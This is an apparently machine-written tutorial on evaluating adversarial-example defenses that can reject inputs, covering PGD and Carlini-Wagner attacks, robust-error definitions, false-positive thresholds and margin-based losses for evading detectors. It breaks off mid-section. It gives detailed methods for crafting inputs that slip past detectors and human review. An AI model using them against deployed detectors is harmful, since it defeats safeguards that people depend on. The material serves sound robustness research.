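# Writing attack objectives for defenses that can reject an input

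## Adversarial examples and defenses that can refuse an input

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually by too little for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives it the wrong label. Researchers showed in 2013 that neural networks that recognise images are vulnerable to such inputs, and they have proposed defenses ever since. Many defenses try to make the model label the altered image correctly. Others let the system decline to label an input that looks suspicious. Such a defense is harder to test, though declining may be easier than labelling correctly, because the attacker must alter the image so that it gets the wrong label and is not refused. A test whose attack is designed only to produce the wrong label can make the defense look stronger than it is.

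Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which take an image x and return one label from a fixed list. The network computes one logit zᵢ, or score, for each of the K classes. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which people read as probabilities. The classifier returns the class with the largest pᵢ. Softmax keeps the order of the logits but compresses large differences between them. With two classes, a lead of 5 in the logits gives a probability of 99.3%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%.

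Three image datasets are common in this research. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. MNIST is the easiest of the three and a poor guide to the others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that some defenses forced an attacker to distort MNIST digits slightly more, but no defense they studied forced the attacker to make visible changes to CIFAR-10 images.

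An untargeted attack succeeds against an ordinary classifier if the altered image x′ gets any label other than the true one, y. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class t in advance and succeeds only if x′ gets that label. Targeted attacks are harder to achieve and untargeted attacks are harder to defend against. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing attacks therefore tend to report targeted results, while papers proposing defenses tend to report untargeted ones.

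The attacker must also keep the altered image close to the original. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed, measured in a stated norm. The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value, L2 measures straight-line distance, and L0 counts the altered pixels. The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 colour values in the image at once, each by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A value of 100, for example, can become anything from 92 to 108.

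That budget is still hard to defend against. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the 98 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for that budget. The most robust model labels 93.6% of clean test images correctly, and 75.28% after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, has altered them. The best undefended classifier labels 99.5% of clean images correctly.

### Two ways to search for an adversarial example

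Nearly every attack with access to the model's internals follows a gradient. The attacker chooses a loss, a number meant to be high when the attack is going well, and computes how it would change with each pixel. The usual first choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which rises as p_y, the probability of the true class, falls.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for adversarial examples within a fixed budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard tool. For an L∞ budget, PGD runs as follows.

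1. Pick a random starting image within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip any value that has moved more than ε from the original, or that has left the valid range of colours.
5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

Each round sets x′ ← Proj(x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y))), where Proj does the clipping. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale. Their early defended network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. A single large gradient step cut that to 56.1%, seven PGD steps to 50.0% and twenty to 45.8%. Because only the attack changed, these results show that measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and that a weak attack leaves this limit too high.

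Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Their attack fixes no budget and looks for the smallest change that works. For a target class t, the L2 version minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t , −κ ).

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second decreases as the target's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and it stops decreasing once the target's logit is larger by κ, which is zero in the basic attack. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label, while a value that is too large moves the image quickly into the target class but farther from the original than necessary. The attack therefore runs many times, using binary search to find the smallest c that still gives the target label.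 A change of variables, writing each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 for any w.

Carlini and Wagner chose a function of the logits after comparing seven candidates for f. The best and worst differed by a factor of three in the quality of the examples they produced. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, performed worst. Its gradient averaged about one millionth near the clean image and about one half at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c worked along the whole path between them. The new attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

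Both searches need a usable gradient, which some defenses do not provide. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduces expectation over transformation (EOT), which can be used against a randomized defense by averaging the gradient over many draws of the randomness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduces backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for components with no useful gradient. BPDA runs the real component forwards but substitutes a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient.

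### How a defense can reject

A defense that can reject an input has a decision rule, the full procedure that turns an input into either a label or a rejection. The defense accepts an input if it returns a label and rejects the input if it abstains or raises a flag. Every such rule also rejects some clean inputs, and the share of clean inputs it rejects is its false-positive rate. A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, since a system that rejects everything detects every attack.

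The simplest rule rejects an input when the network's confidence, meaning its largest class probability, falls below a set threshold. This works only if adversarial examples get low confidence, which ordinary training does not ensure. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained the network to spread its probability more evenly across the classes as an attack moves the image further from the original. They then set the threshold so that the defense rejects at most 1% of the clean images it would have labelled correctly.

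A defense can also use a separate detector. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to the inner layers of a trained classifier to estimate the probability that an input is adversarial. They trained this network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) instead built the detector into the classifier by adding a class for adversarial examples and training the model to recognise them. For example, a digit recogniser would have an eleventh label for rejected inputs.

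An agreement check needs no new training. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) runs the model on the original image and on simplified copies with fewer colour levels or some blurring. The model should still classify a clean picture of a truck as a truck once it is simplified, but a finely tuned perturbation may not survive. If the predictions differ by more than a threshold, the defense rejects the input. Against eleven attacks that took no account of the check, it detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with around 5% false positives.

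Finally, a defense can run a statistical test on the model's internal values. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) is based on the conjecture that random noise hardly changes the gaps between the logits of a clean image, but pushes those of an adversarial image back towards the true class. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the defense makes many noisy copies of the input, computes the logits of each and runs the test on them. Unlike an agreement check, the test measures how the logits shift, so it can reject an image whose label never changes.

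### A rejection that proves little

Suppose a defense accepts an image only if the top class probability is at least 0.90, and the attacker starts from a picture of a cat. The numbers below are invented, and the other seven CIFAR-10 classes have probabilities near zero.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Deer | Cross-entropy loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Accepted as cat |
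| Altered image A | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3.91 | Rejected |
| Altered image B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 3.22 | Accepted as dog |

Consider two altered images, A and B, that both lie within the budget and are both misclassified. The defense rejects A for low confidence but accepts B. An evaluator runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss and gets A, whose label has changed from cat to dog. Because the defense rejects A, the evaluator records that it held on this input, even though B is a successful attack. More steps or random starts would not have helped, because the loss does not measure whether the defense accepts an image, and A has the higher loss, so even a perfect optimiser would choose it over B.

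Stutz and colleagues make the same observation about their own defense. Maximising cross-entropy only lowers the probability of the true class, whether the remainder goes to one wrong class or is spread over several. Their attack instead maximises the largest probability of any wrong class. In the table, this probability is 0.50 for A and 0.95 for B, so the objective correctly ranks B above A.

### What the attacker knows

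The evaluator in the example behaved like an attacker who did not know about the threshold. In their 2017 study of ten detection methods, Carlini and Wagner separated three levels of attacker knowledge, and the distinction is still useful.

A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. This tests whether the detector catches ordinary attacks, and any serious proposal should pass. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its parameters. This attacker can train a substitute on separate data, attack that, and hope that the adversarial examples also work on the real system, as they often do. This tests how much protection comes from keeping the parameters secret. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the parameters and can include the detector's output in the loss.

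Defenders usually claim white-box robustness, meaning that the defense holds even against an attacker who knows the architecture, the weights, the decision rule and everything else except the outcome of any random draws made at test time. That claim has to be tested against an attacker with all of this knowledge. If an attacker who knows less succeeds, the claim is false, because a fully informed attacker could do the same, but a less informed attacker's failure is no evidence that the claim is true. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

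The gap between the levels can be very large. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the extra-class defense of Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5% of the examples made by an unaware attacker, but when they attacked the defended model directly, they succeeded every time. Grosse and colleagues added a footnote conceding that optimisation-based attacks defeat their method.

Detectors have improved since then, but the two tests still give different results. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second network on attacks aimed at both networks together, and rejects an image when this verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with about 5% of clean images rejected, roughly 57% of the targeted examples that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier when the attack took it into account. The share was about 96% under an L2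 attack of a kind not used in the verifier's training. These rates are high for a 2026 defense, but they are more informative than a 98% detection rate against an attacker who was not trying to avoid detection.

An attacker who knows everything about a defense can still fail by using that knowledge badly. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, not all of which can reject inputs. The original papers had already tested nearly all of them against adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for a particular defense. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen with tools that were already well known. In several of the original evaluations, as in the cat example, the loss was such a poor stand-in for success that an attacker who maximized it exactly might still have failed.

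## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

An attack loss only approximates success, so an evaluator has to define success before writing one. In the cat example, image B succeeds by any standard, because the defense accepts it as a dog. Image A is harder to score. The defense avoided a wrong label by rejecting it, but the attacker still prevented the correct label, which the defense had given before the image was altered. Published evaluations differ in how they score such cases, how many clean inputs the defense may reject, whether the attacker must reach a chosen wrong class, and which inputs the final percentage leaves out.

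### Two definitions of robust error

Let f(x) be the output of the whole decision rule on an input x. It is either a label or the symbol ⊥, which stands for a rejection. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between the original and the altered input, in whatever norm the evaluator has chosen. The standard robust error at budget ε is

R_ε(f) = E[ max_{x′: d(x,x′) ≤ ε} 1{ f(x′) ≠ y } ].

1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore 1 if any allowed alteration gives an output other than the true label y, and E takes the average over all inputs. Since ⊥ is not the true label, a rejection counts as an error, just like a wrong answer.

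Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more lenient definition for defenses that can reject. This robust error with detection is

R^det_ε(f) = E[ max( 1{ f(x) ≠ y }, max_{x′: d(x,x′) ≤ ε} 1{ f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ) ].

An input now counts as an error if the defense mislabels or rejects its clean version, or if it accepts and mislabels any allowed altered version. Rejecting an altered version does not count as an error. Subtracting either error rate from 1 gives the matching robust accuracy.

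The term 1{ f(x) ≠ y } rules out a trivial solution. Without it, a defense that rejects everything would have an error of 0% instead of 100%, because no alteration could get a wrong label accepted. But the term counts a rejection as an error only when the input is clean. Suppose a defense labels every clean test image correctly and rejects any image that differs from a clean one by even a single grey level. Its robust error with detection is 0%, but its standard robust error is 100%.

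### Fixing the false-positive rate

Most detectors give each input a score, and the defense rejects inputs that score above a threshold. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) treat this threshold as the defender's choice because it sets the false-positive rate. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs, so the same detector can have almost any detection rate, depending on the threshold.

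The defender has to choose the rejection threshold before the attack begins, because "accepted" has no definite meaning until then. An evaluator who waits to see the attacked inputs can pick the threshold that best separates those attacks from clean data, which no deployed system could do. Stutz and colleagues therefore set their 1% limit using clean examples alone, and only then measure robustness on the examples that the defense does not reject.

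Other evaluations use the same order with different limits. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) allows the defense to reject 5% of correctly classified examples. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, allow 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10, and set the thresholds on 1,000 images that they use for nothing else.

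These limits cover only the clean inputs that the network labels correctly. Rejecting a clean image that the network would have mislabelled prevents a mistake but still leaves the user without an answer. When these rejections are counted too, the overall false-positive rate can be much higher than the stated limit. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Chen and colleagues, one defense with its threshold set for 5% rejected 13% of all clean test images. Readers who see "5% false positives" therefore need to know whether the rate covers all clean images or only those the network labels correctly.

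The tolerable false alarm rate depends on the number of clean inputs and on who deals with the false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety training. It uses a 5% limit for comparison with earlier evaluations and a 1% limit to better reflect real use, where false alarms take up analysts' time. A service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would raise 50,000 false alarms a day at 5% and 10,000 at 1%.

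Bryniarski and colleagues measure attack success at a fixed false-positive rate. Their success rate at N, or SR@N, is the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the defense rejects N% of clean inputs. An attack succeeds only if the classifier returns the target class and the detector doesn't flag the input. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that every altered input got the target label and the detector caught 6% of them, or that 94% got the target label and the detector caught none.

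They report SR@5 because many earlier papers set the defense to reject 5% of clean inputs. They report SR@50 as an extreme case, since a defense that rejects half of all clean inputs loses about half its accuracy. SR@50 is useful for comparing strong attacks. Against one CIFAR-10 detector, with a budget of 0.01 on a 0–1 scale, two of their attacks had similar SR@5 scores of 100% and 99.8%. At SR@50 the scores were 93% and 50.5%, so the defender has no practical threshold that would stop the first attack.

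### Which wrong answers count, and out of how many

Bryniarski and colleagues use SR@N as a targeted measure, drawing the target at random from the wrong classes. Both robust-error formulas are untargeted, because any accepted wrong label counts. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a targeted success rate is a lower bound on the untargeted rate. Bryniarski and colleagues say targeted attacks are roughly an order of magnitude harder.

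Although a high targeted success rate is strong evidence against a defense, a low one is only weak evidence in its favour. If an attack on a CIFAR-10 image fails to reach one randomly chosen wrong class, eight others remain untried. Rejection makes this problem worse because the defense may reject inputs that reach the easiest wrong class. A multi-targeted attack addresses this by running a targeted attack once for every wrong class and keeping the best result.

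The set of images used to compute a rate also matters. *VoteAlign* (2026) presents a detector for CLIP, a widely used image model, and computes its detection rate only on images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors on the same attacked images, but it does not estimate robust error because it leaves out clean images that the classifier mislabels or the detector rejects. The attacker in that evaluation is also zero-knowledge.

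Attack success rates can be hard to compare across defenses. For malware detectors, the rate usually covers only the malware that a model detected before the attack. Each model is therefore tested on a different set of files, and one that catches only the obvious cases may look hard to evade. To avoid this problem, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) attacks only the files that every model detects at the same false-positive rate.

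### One set of results, several scores

An invented example shows how much these choices can change a result. An evaluator tests a defense on 100 inputs. When the inputs are clean, the defense mislabels 6 and rejects 5, and the attack does not change these 11 outcomes. Of the other 89, the attack gets 30 accepted with a wrong label. It changes the classifier's label on another 40, but the defense rejects them. The defense still labels the remaining 19 correctly.

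| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, rejection as an error | 19 of 100 | 19% |
| Robust accuracy with detection | 19 + 40 of 100 | 59% |
| The same, with clean rejections also free | 19 + 40 + 5 of 100 | 64% |
| Detection rate on inputs whose label the attack changed | 40 of 70 | 57% |
| Attack success on inputs that were right when clean | 30 of 89 | 34% |
| Accuracy on accepted inputs only | 19 of 55 | 35% |

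A paper could correctly describe this defense as 59% robust or 19% robust, depending on how it defines robustness. Accuracy on accepted inputs is the easiest of these scores to misread, because it doesn't measure how many inputs the defense accepted. If the defense had rejected every input except the 19 it got right, this score would be 100%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far therefore describe the performance of a model that can abstain in terms of both how good its predictions are and how often it makes them.

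The 19% may also be too high. The attack in the example searched for wrong labels that the defense would accept. A different attack might easily have made the defense reject some of the 19 inputs that survived, and the standard definition also counts those rejections as errors. An evaluator who uses that definition therefore also needs to run a forced rejection attack, which tries to make the defense reject an input it should have classified.

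Rejection can also depend on the other inputs. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) studies systems that send the most unusual files, usually the top 500, to a human analyst. In its overall success rate, an attack counts only if the malware passes as harmless software and stays out of the top 500. A longer list is harder to evade, so its length acts as the rejection threshold and has to be reported with the result.

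### When rejecting a small change costs more

Robust error with detection treats the rejection of a barely altered image in the same way as the rejection of a heavily altered one. Chen and colleagues argue that the two should not cost the same. A classifier can often label a slightly altered image correctly, so refusing it wastes a good answer. With a large alteration, rejection may be the best available outcome. They express this with a rejection loss ℓ(r), a number between 0 and 1 that gives the cost of rejecting an input altered by an amount r, and that never increases as r grows. They use two forms:

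- The step loss is 1 if r ≤ α₀ε and 0 otherwise. Rejecting anything altered by less than a chosen fraction α₀ of the budget is a full error, and rejecting anything beyond that is free.
- The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)^t. The cost falls smoothly from 1 for a clean input to 0 at the full budget, in a straight line if t = 1 and more steeply at first if t is larger.

The total robust loss then charges each input for the worst thing the attacker can do to it:

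When a classifier f can reject an input, an attack can succeed by making f accept a perturbed input and give it the wrong label, or by making f reject it. The loss L_ε(f; ℓ) = E[ max_{x′: d(x,x′) ≤ ε} max( 1{ f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} }, 1{ f(x′) = ⊥ } · ℓ(d(x, x′)) ) ] covers both cases. Here y is the correct label, ⊥ means rejection, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the original input x and the perturbed input x′. An accepted input with the wrong label has a loss of 1, a rejected input has a loss of ℓ(d(x, x′)), which depends on the size of the perturbation, and an accepted input with the correct label has a loss of 0. L_ε is the expected value of the highest loss an attacker can cause within distance ε of x.

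The loss is 1 if the defense accepts an input and labels it wrongly, no matter how far the attacker moved the input within the budget. If the defense rejects the input, the loss is ℓ, which depends on how far the attacker had to move the input to cause the rejection.

The right rejection loss varies from one application to another, and a researcher testing a defense may not know it. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a curve, from which a reader can work out the total for any such loss. For each α between 0 and 1, the curve gives

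R_ε(f, α) = E[ max( max_{x′: d(x,x′) ≤ αε} 1{ f(x′) ≠ y }, max_{x″: d(x,x″) ≤ ε} 1{ f(x″) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ) ].

A rejection counts as an error within the smaller distance αε, but not between αε and ε. The formula gives robust error with detection at α = 0 and the standard robust error at α = 1, so the curve connects the two definitions. The total loss is the curve's height at α₀ for a step loss, and the area beneath the curve for a ramp loss with t = 1. For the invented defense above, the curve would start at 41% and end at 81%. If it rose in a straight line, the ramp loss would be 61%.

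Measuring the curve requires two attacks on each input. The inner attack searches within αε for a perturbation that the defense rejects, and the outer attack searches within ε for one that the defense accepts and misclassifies. The input counts as an error if either attack succeeds.

An evaluation that uses the usual definition can miss that a defense rejects images with very small changes. Chen and colleagues tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), the method of Stutz and colleagues, on MNIST. At a budget of 0.4, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, CCAT had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%, and it rejected only 1.82% of clean test images. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, the attack found an altered version that CCAT rejected, with a change of at most 0.02, or about five grey levels out of 255.

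The table compares its total robust loss with that of consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), a defense that Chen and colleagues propose. CPR rejects an input if the predicted label changes for some nearby input. Here it runs on a network trained on attacked images, and the budget is again 0.4.

| Rejections that count as errors | CCAT | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs only (α₀ = 0) | 0.245 | 0.096 |
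| Changes up to 0.004 (α₀ = 0.01) | 0.252 | 0.096 |
| Changes up to 0.02 (α₀ = 0.05) | 0.994 | 0.097 |
| Changes up to 0.04 (α₀ = 0.1) | 1.000 | 0.098 |

With the same network and budget, CCAT goes from failing on a quarter of the images to failing on nearly all of them. An attacker can almost always force a rejection with a tiny change, but these worst-case results don't show that CCAT would reject most images with a little camera noise.

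The choice of rejection loss can also change which defense has the lower loss. At the smaller MNIST budget of 0.3, when rejecting altered images carried no penalty, CPR had a loss of 0.039, compared with 0.084 for a plain confidence threshold on the same kind of network. Under the ramp loss with t = 1, CPR's loss was 0.295 and the plain threshold's was 0.117. Chen and colleagues explain that small changes to MNIST digits are easy to classify correctly, while CPR tends to reject large changes, and this ramp loss still penalizes those rejections.

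Being able to reject inputs can still help a defense when rejecting a slightly altered input counts as an error. Chen and colleagues give an example with a two-class classifier that labels every clean input correctly, where every input lies at least ¾ε from the decision boundary. The defense rejects anything within ¼ε of that boundary. An alteration of up to ½ε leaves the input on the correct side and outside the rejection zone, so the defense still answers correctly. A larger alteration can push the input at most ¼ε past the boundary, where the defense rejects it. The defense therefore makes no errors for any α up to ½. Without the option to reject, the classifier would fail on every input that lies between ¾ε and ε from the boundary.

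### Whether rejection should be free

Tramèr's definition does not penalize a defense for rejecting an altered input, and Stutz and colleagues also treat such a rejection as a good outcome. They argue that a network cannot sensibly extend its confident predictions to every altered image. With a large enough perturbation budget, an altered image can even match a clean image from another class, so keeping the original label would be a mistake. It is then more reasonable for the network to give a low confidence and for the defense to reject the input.

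The defender's task can still be hard when rejecting an adversarial input doesn't count as an error. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a learner that labels a stream of T inputs, most of them natural and some chosen by an adversary. The learner sees the true label after each round but never finds out which inputs the adversary chose. Its combined error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of abstentions on natural inputs. But the adversary can make its inputs look just like natural ones, and then any abstention may count as an error.

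Edelman and Goel prove that, even in a very simple class of problems, a learner that does not know how natural inputs are distributed must make a combined error of order √T over T rounds. Earlier work had shown that a learner with full knowledge of the distribution can keep this error to order log T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. The result concerns a learner facing a stream of inputs, not a fixed image classifier, but in both settings the penalty for refusing clean inputs stops a defense from avoiding errors simply by rejecting more inputs.

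Chen and colleagues use self-driving cars to argue against treating rejection as harmless. If a car's sign classifier rejects an altered "speed limit 60" sign, the car may not know how to react, and a person may have to step in. Rejecting the sign may be much safer than misreading the limit, but the attacker has still disrupted the journey.

In *ATRO*, Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020) take a simpler approach. They assign every rejection the same loss c, whether the input is clean or altered, and every wrong answer a loss of 1. They require c to lie between 0 and ½. At c = 0, the defense can reject everything with no loss, the trivial solution that Tramèr's clean-input term rules out. At ½ or more, there is no reason to reject, because their setting has two classes and a coin flip would be wrong only half the time. With c = 0.2, the invented defense above would have an average loss of 0.45, from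 36 wrong answers at 1 each and 45 rejections at 0.2 each.

Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, use a fixed rejection penalty in the same range. They have medical diagnosis and finance in mind, where abstaining does less harm than a mistake but still does some. *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025) notes that the penalty can be adjusted to what is tolerable in each field. A fixed penalty suits cases where every refusal leads to the same follow-up, such as a second reading by a doctor. Chen and colleagues' losses fit better where refusing a nearly clean input is worse than refusing a badly distorted one.

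Whether a rejection should count as a successful attack depends largely on whose input is rejected. If attackers submit their own file, such as a piece of malware, a rejection mostly hurts them, so an evaluation can reasonably treat it as harmless as long as rejections are easy to handle. If the attacker alters something that other people depend on, such as a road sign, a rejection hurts those people, and an evaluation that treats it as harmless leaves this out.

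Rejecting an attacker's own input can still do harm when people review the rejections. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, considers a website where a classifier screens posts and a detector sends suspicious ones to human moderators. The attack rewrites a post so that the detector raises an alarm while the classifier still labels the post correctly and its meaning stays the same. The moderators lose time and find nothing wrong with the classification. After enough of these alarms, they may stop trusting the detector or the company may drop it, which would leave the site open to ordinary attacks. None of these posts would count as a failure under robust error with detection, because the classifier was right and the only thing that went wrong was a rejection.

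## Turning a decision rule into a loss function

A success criterion gives only a yes or no for each altered image. A gradient attack needs a number that rises as the image gets closer to success, so that each step has a direction. An evaluator can get that number by writing the decision rule as a list of inequalities and measuring how close the image is to meeting each one.

### From inequalities to one number

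Suppose the attack succeeds only if the defense accepts the altered image and gives it a wrong label. The evaluator can build the loss in four steps.

1. Choose a wrong class t and write down every inequality that must hold for the defense to return t.
2. Turn each inequality into a margin by moving everything to one side, so that the result is positive exactly when the inequality holds.
3. Use the smallest margin as the loss, L = min(m₁, …, mₙ), and maximise it within the perturbation budget.
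4. Check that the loss is consistent, meaning that the image with the highest loss is a success whenever any success exists.

If the margins are right, the minimum always passes this check. It is positive exactly when every margin is positive, which happens exactly when the defense returns t. So if some image within the budget succeeds, its loss is above zero, and the image with the highest loss must succeed too. The optimiser may still fail to find that image, even though the objective is correct.

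In the earlier cat example, the defense accepts an image only if the top probability is at least 0.90. For the target class dog, the label margin is the dog logit minus the largest other logit. The acceptance margin can be log(p/(1 − p)) − log(0.90/0.10), where p is the probability of dog. Image A, which the defense rejected, has a label margin of 0.04 and an acceptance margin of −2.20. Image B, which it accepted, has margins of 3.17 and 0.75. The minimum of the two margins is −2.20 for A and 0.75 for B, so it ranks B above A, unlike cross-entropy.

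The label margin is unnecessary here, because a class with a probability of 0.90 must be the top class. Dropping a redundant condition makes the attack easier to debug. Tramèr and colleagues kept all their attacks as close to plain gradient descent as they could and added a component only when a simpler attack failed.

For most defenses the label margin is z_t − max_{i≠t} z_i, and only the acceptance margin changes with the rule. In the table below, τ is the defender's threshold and g_j(x′) is the j-th altered copy of the image. The quantity s_{t,i}(x′) is the average amount by which random noise raises the logit of class i relative to that of class t.

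| Kind of rule | Condition for accepting x′ as class t | Acceptance margin |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | p_t ≥ τ | log(p_t/(1 − p_t)) − log(τ/(1 − τ)) |
| Separate detector, score D high for suspicious inputs | D(x′) ≤ τ | τ − D(x′) |
| Extra adversarial class, number K + 1 | z_t > z_{K+1} | z_t − z_{K+1} |
| One detector per class, score h_t high for clean inputs | h_t(x′) ≥ τ | h_t(x′) − τ |
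| Agreement check on probabilities | ‖p(x′) − p(g_j(x′))‖₁ ≤ τ for every copy | τ − max_j ‖p(x′) − p(g_j(x′))‖₁ |
| Agreement check on labels | Every copy also gets label t | min_j [ z_t(g_j(x′)) − max_{i≠t} z_i(g_j(x′)) ] |
| Statistical test on noisy copies | s_{t,i}(x′) ≤ τ_{t,i} for every other class i | min_{i≠t} [ τ_{t,i} − s_{t,i}(x′) ] |

If the defense adds an extra class for adversarial inputs, the two margins merge into one, and the attack is an ordinary targeted attack on a classifier with K + 1 classes. If the rule uses random noise, the attacker applies expectation over transformation (EOT) to the margin.

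Sometimes a correct margin gives the optimiser no useful gradient. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that counts how many attack steps it takes to change an image's label, and rejects the image if the count is too high. The threshold minus the count is a valid margin. But the count is a whole number, and a tiny change to the image usually leaves it the same, so the gradient is zero. Hu and colleagues used BPDA to get around this, but Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA suits only functions that are already almost differentiable. An evaluator who replaces the count with a smoother quantity has a new loss and needs to repeat the consistency check.

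The same margins work for forced rejection. The defense rejects an image if any acceptance margin is negative, so the attacker pushes the smallest one below zero and leaves out the label margin.

An evaluator can test a loss with little effort in two ways. The first is to run the decision rule on the images with the highest loss and check whether it accepts them. The second is to remove the limit on perturbation size. Tramèr and colleagues note that an attack with no such limit should succeed every time, so if it ever fails, the loss or the optimiser is at fault.

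### Why adding the margins can mislead

Many attacks maximise the sum of the margins instead of the smallest margin, which can score a rejected image above a successful one. An image with a label margin of +5 and an acceptance margin of −1 has a sum of 4, but the attack fails because the defense rejects the image. An image with margins of +0.5 and +0.5 succeeds, but its sum is only 1. Taking the smaller margin gives −1 for the first image and +0.5 for the second, which ranks the successful image higher.

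A large enough weight on the acceptance margin would put this pair in the right order, but it would also favor an image with margins of −1 and +5, which fails as an attack because it has the wrong label.

A loss function gets harder to control as you add terms. Hu and colleagues tested their detector with a loss of four terms: one to fool the classifier, one to keep the prediction steady under noise, and two to keep the image from looking too far from a decision boundary. Only one term had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the term for fooling the classifier would outweigh the other three, so that removing them would change the final image very little.

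The minimum also has a drawback. Its gradient is the gradient of the smallest margin, so each step is based on that margin alone. This does no harm while the other margins are much larger. But when two margins are nearly equal, a step that raises one may lower the other, and the image can move back and forth with little progress.

A smooth approximation reduces this problem:

L_β = −(1/β) · log( exp(−βm₁) + … + exp(−βmₙ) ).

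The gradient of L_β combines the gradients of all the margins and gives the most weight to the smallest margin. L_β is never larger than the true minimum, so a positive value guarantees that the attack succeeds. It falls short of the minimum by at most log(n)/β, which is 0.07 for two margins and β = 10. Other attacks optimize one condition until the image meets it and then move to the next, or alternate between the gradients.

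### Why logits usually work better than probabilities

Once the network is confident, changing the logits hardly changes the probability. With two classes, the slope of p with respect to the gap between the logits is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the logits are equal and about 0.000045 when they differ by 10. The gap itself has a slope of 1 everywhere. An attack that starts from a confidently classified image therefore gets a much smaller gradient from the probability than from the logits.

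Carlini and Wagner found a similar weakness in cross-entropy when they compared loss functions. Tramèr and colleagues note that the gradient of a logit margin tends to stay within a factor of ten.

For a single loss under an L∞ budget, standard PGD hides most of this difference because it uses only the sign of each gradient value. The two losses then usually give success rates within a few percentage points of each other. But in the evaluation by Hu and colleagues, at a budget of 0.1, cross-entropy succeeded 8.5% of the time and the logit margin more than 32%. Tramèr and colleagues found that the evaluation's PGD code left out the sign. Taking the sign does not help when a loss adds two terms, because the larger gradient has already swamped the smaller one in the sum.

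When a rule puts its threshold on a probability, the evaluator can avoid the flat part of the curve by converting both sides to log-odds, as in the first row of the table. The conversion preserves order, so the margin is positive for exactly the same images. An agreement check that compares whole probability vectors has no such exact conversion, so an attacker who matches logits instead is using an approximation.

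### One targeted attack per wrong class

The loss for an untargeted attack is the best of the targeted losses:

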